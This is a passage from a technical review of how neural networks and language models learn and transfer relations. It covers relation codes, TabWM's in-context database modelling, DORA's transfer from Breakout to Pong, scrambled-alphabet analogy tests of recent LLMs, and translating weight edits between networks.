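Networks with small vocabularies first mastered the task by some statistical method, and the role state appeared only when training continued long afterwards. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's account of children, in which a new representation emerges after success, something McClelland conceded his own networks lacked. The resemblance is limited, because an external training procedure kept changing these networks and nothing suggests that they could inspect the result.

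Doumas, Puebla and their colleagues claimed that broad generalisation requires a way to bind roles to fillers, and that ordinary networks do not have one. These experiments support the first claim fairly well, because the networks that failed when roles were reversed lacked a usable role state. The second claim now seems to apply only to networks trained on data with little variety.

### New relations among known items

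When the items are familiar and the relation is not, the network already has usable vectors for the items and needs only a way to relate them. An old experiment shows what it gains from keeping the relation in a vector of its own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning*, trained networks to judge common-sense statements, such as that a camel is capable of journeying across a desert. Each relation had a code $c$ of 50 numbers, which fed into every layer:

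$$z^{(\ell)} = \max\big(0,\; W^{(\ell)} z^{(\ell-1)} + B^{(\ell)} c\big).$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$, $W^{(\ell)}$ and $B^{(\ell)}$ are weights that all relations share, and the formula omits constant terms. Negative totals become zero, so the code can switch units off, much as the question did in the toy selector of Ravfogel and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues trained the network on 13 relations and held back a fourteenth, "causes desire". They froze everything the network had learned and trained only the 50 numbers that represent the new relation. Accuracy on it improved considerably with just 5–20% of its 4,800 training examples. As with Lampinen and McClelland's task vectors, accuracy on the old relations could not fall, because nothing they depended on changed.

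They also tried updating all the weights. As they added examples, accuracy on the new relation rose from 77.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on the 13 old ones fell from 85.9% to 82.0%. (Guessing would score 50%.) A second network, which received the code only at its input, reached 94.6% on the new relation, but its accuracy on the old ones fell from 85.6% to 75.5%. It had also learned less than the first network when only the code could change. Plausibly, the code had little influence on the later layers, so the network relied more on the shared weights.

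The experiment covers only one new relation, and the second phase of training apparently included no examples of the old ones, though these would probably have reduced forgetting. But the trade-off still applies. Fu and colleagues used the same method on a 2026 model, Qwen3-VL, when they trained a vector for "above" and kept the model's weights frozen.

Some newer networks can infer a new relation from examples without further training. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) applies this to databases that change when someone acts on them. For instance, expediting an order might update the order and its shipment, use up the remaining stock and delay a different order. The model, TabWM, receives up to 64 past actions and their effects, but not the rules behind them, and must predict which entries a new action will change, and to what. Its weights stay fixed, so whatever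 it learns about a particular database exists only in its activations.

Zhang and Kasneci scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 when the model lists every change correctly and adds no false ones. On 512 unfamiliar databases, the score rose from 0.016 with no past actions to 0.685 with 64. In a separate test, pairing each action with the wrong effects cut the score from 0.664 to 0.006 or 0.041, depending on the shuffling method. The model was therefore relying on which action had caused which effects. It also did more than repeat old changes. With four earlier uses of the same action among 16 examples, it scored 0.700, while a method that copied the earlier pattern of changes scored 0.216.

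In another test, the actions kept their names but had different effects. TabWM still scored 0.378 with 16 examples and 0.604 with 64. Redefining many relations at once is the hardest task for methods that edit weights, but TabWM needed only a different set of examples to do it.

All of these databases used effects from 13 families in the model's training data, so Zhang and Kasneci added four rules of kinds that were not in it. The table shows the scores with 64 past actions, first for finding the right entries and then for also giving the right new values.

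| New kind of rule | Right entries | Right entries and values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a value from a linked record | 0.702 | 0.089 |
| Multiply by the value in another cell | 0.910 | 0.031 |
| Spread a quantity over related rows | 0.332 | 0.267 |
| Act only if a linked record meets a condition | 0.561 | 0.077 |

Zhang and Kasneci conclude that knowledge of where an action has its effects transfers further than knowledge of the exact values. Three of the rules fit this conclusion very well. For multiplication, the model almost always found the right cells but almost never the right numbers. The structure of a relation can thus carry over to a new case without the function that fills in the answer. The exception is the rule for spreading a quantity, where the model mostly got the values right too once it had found the cells. That rule uses sums and proportions, and the model has built-in routes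 for both.

Qwen3-32B, a general language model, did less well than TabWM when given the same examples as text, and it depended more on names. With arbitrary labels for tables, columns and actions, Qwen scored 0.407, while TabWM, which has about 25 million parameters, scored 0.687. Readable labels such as "restock_customer" raised Qwen's score to 0.527 and left TabWM's almost unchanged, so part of the knowledge Qwen applies to a new database is evidently tied to familiar words.

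### New domains with the same structure

Breakout and Pong look very different, but a player can carry over the idea of keeping the paddle in line with the ball. The paddle moves left and right along the bottom of the screen in Breakout, and up and down at the side in Pong. Doumas and colleagues had people play one game for 50 minutes and the other for 10, and found transfer in both directions.

They gave the same problem to DORA, their model that binds roles to fillers by timing. DORA first watched 250 games of random play and learned relations such as right-of and above from the screens. It then played 1,000 games of Breakout and learned rules such as "if the ball is right of the paddle, move right". It also represented the move as a relation, in which the paddle ends up right of where it was.

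When DORA was given Pong, it compared the available moves with those it had already learned. Moving up puts the paddle above its old position, which corresponds to moving right in Breakout, since both mean "more" along some dimension. From that match, DORA inferred the rest of the rule, that it should move up if the ball is above the paddle. It played well from its first game of Pong, with no further learning.

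Doumas and colleagues compared DORA with four other networks: two that learned by reward, one trained on correct moves, and one designed to process objects and their connections as a graph. Three of the four received the same preprocessed objects as DORA. All four played Breakout well after 4,000 to 31,000 games, but then scored zero at Pong. After learning Pong, they could barely play Breakout any more, whereas DORA returned to it with little difficulty.

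The return to Breakout is a weaker result than it seems. The other networks had trained on Pong in the meantime and DORA had not, so nothing could have overwritten its knowledge of Breakout. Not needing to train on Pong is still an advantage of DORA.

To check that the bindings were responsible, Doumas and colleagues weakened the inhibition that makes DORA's units fire in turn. When they did this from the start, DORA learned no useful relations, still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games and failed at Pong. When they did it only after DORA had learned Breakout, it still failed at Pong. The rules were in memory, but DORA could no longer represent which object was above which. DORA could also transfer relations from pictures to a game. After learning relations from 300 pictures of simple objects, it needed 800 games to learn Breakout, compared with 1,250 when it started from nothing.

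The modellers helped DORA with the hardest part by specifying which relations mattered, namely the ball's position relative to the paddle and to its own earlier position. The comparison networks had to learn without this help, and their training data were very uniform because they came from a single game. Given Li and Webb's results, we can infer little from these networks' failure at Pong about how the same designs would perform after more varied training.

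Graeme Halford, Bain and colleagues (1998) studied this kind of transfer in people, using shapes and trigrams (strings of three letters) that carry no everyday meaning. Their five experiments, reported in *Induction of Relational Schemas*, tested whether people form a coherent representation of a task's structure from specific instances.

An invented example shows how much knowing such a structure can help. Suppose four trigrams form a ring, a circle means "move one place round" and a triangle means "move two places", which gives eight combinations of shape and trigram to learn. Someone who has learned them all then gets four new trigrams and two new shapes. If a star turns the first trigram into the second and the second into the third, the star must mean one place. From those two examples, the learner can work out the star's other two answers and all four for the remaining shape. Someone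 who had only memorised the original eight answers would have to learn the new ones individually.

In *Acquisition of structured knowledge without instruction*, Halford and Busby Grant tested whether people had learned a structure by checking whether they could map it onto new material and so produce instances they had never seen. People learned the structure effectively by completing instances, even though nobody explained it to them.

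A similar test for language models uses a rearranged alphabet. If the order of letters is m, q, a, t, z and "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z". The model must apply the familiar relation "next letter" to a new order. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, recount a dispute over such puzzles. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply while people's stayed high. Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better on rearranged alphabets if they could run code for steps such as counting.

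Long and colleagues gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in one scrambled alphabet. The problems covered six operations, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or repairing a wrong letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for sequences of neighbouring letters and for sequences of every second letter.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
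| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

On the harder version, four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study. Merely memorising the ordinary alphabet can't explain the best model's results. The weaker models did much worse on some tasks than their averages suggest. On the harder version, Qwen repaired only 3% of the faulty sequences and GLM 7%.

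The models received no ordinary-alphabet problems for comparison, so their errors may reflect general difficulty with the operations rather than a failure to transfer them. The scores also do not show what form the relation takes inside the models. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier problems at low reasoning effort, ten points below its score at high effort. Some of its success may therefore come from working through the letters one at a time in its written reasoning, where the relation is explicit whatever its form in the weights.

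Work on the models' internals suggests that finding a relation and applying it are separate problems. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that the relational information in a model's activations differed markedly between the analogies it solved and those it got wrong. The model also had difficulty using that information, even when it had identified the relation. The two steps are also separate in Li and Webb's small networks, which identified the pattern with the same kind of attention heads as Llama but applied it by a different mechanism.

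### Another network

Even within one layer, a network's weights depend on an arbitrary numbering of its units. Swapping two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes. The number of equivalent orderings for a layer of 100 units has 158 digits. Nothing makes two networks that start training from different random weights arrive at the same ordering.

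This is enough to make a copied edit change the wrong fact. Suppose network A represents the key for France's capital as (1, 0) and the key for Italy's as (0, 1), and network B has them the other way round. An engineer works out the plain edit for A, which adds $d\,(1,0)$ to the matrix, where the column vector $d$ represents Lyon minus Paris. The engineer then adds the same numbers to B's matrix. In B, the edit leaves France's output unchanged and adds $d$ to Italy's. If B also numbers its output units differently, $d$ no longer represents Lyon minus Paris there.

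An exact translation exists if the two networks' vectors differ only by a linear change of coordinates. Let $P$ turn A's keys into B's, and let $Q$ turn A's outputs into B's. Then

$$W_B = Q\,W_A\,P^{-1}, \qquad \Delta W_B = Q\,\Delta W_A\,P^{-1}.$$

Translating the plain edit, which writes along the key itself, from A to B gives a different result from computing it afresh in B, unless $P$ preserves lengths and angles. The least-squares edit behind ROME gives the same matrix either way, provided the keys protected in the two networks correspond, because its factor $C^{-1}$ compensates for any stretching.

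Transferring a single fact therefore doesn't require $P$ and $Q$. An engineer can send only the triple (France, capital, Lyon) and let an editor compute the change from B's own keys. Translation would be more useful for something that has no short description, such as a relation vector $v$ learned by training, which would become $Qv$ in the second network.

To estimate $Q$, an engineer could run both networks on the same texts and fit a matrix to the pairs of activations. If both use vectors of 4,096 components, $Q$ has about 16.8 million entries, and determining them takes at least 4,096 independent pairs, or more if the relationship is noisy. The fit would be reliable only for the kinds of content in the texts. This is much easier for copies of the same model, because they share coordinates until further training makes them diverge.

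A linear translation between two networks may not exist, because they can solve the same problem in different ways. Llama completes the ABA pattern with one set of heads that predicts the next role and another that retrieves the word. Li and Webb's transformers instead rotate the activations so that the right word ends up where the output layer reads it. A vector taken from Llama's role-predicting heads would have nothing to act on in those transformers. Even within one model, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation were almost unrelated when the questions had different formats.

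Li and Webb's method carried over from transformers to the network without attention, but they had to obtain new role vectors for each network by averaging that network's own activations.

Some relations are less tied to coordinates than others. The subtraction test for sameness gives zero for identical vectors in any coordinates, as long as both vectors use the same ones. It could work in another network with little change, perhaps just a new threshold for how large a difference counts. This may also be part of why Geiger and colleagues could feed their network its own internal vectors in place of items and still get better than chance. "Capital of" is harder to transfer, because whether a matrix that turns France into Paris in one network also does so in another depends on where both networks put France and Paris.

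Training one network on another's answers can also transfer relations. Gao and colleagues did this with two copies of a model. The two networks don't need to share coordinates, and the second stores the relation in its own way. The training carries the usual risk of disrupting whatever else is stored in the second network's weights.
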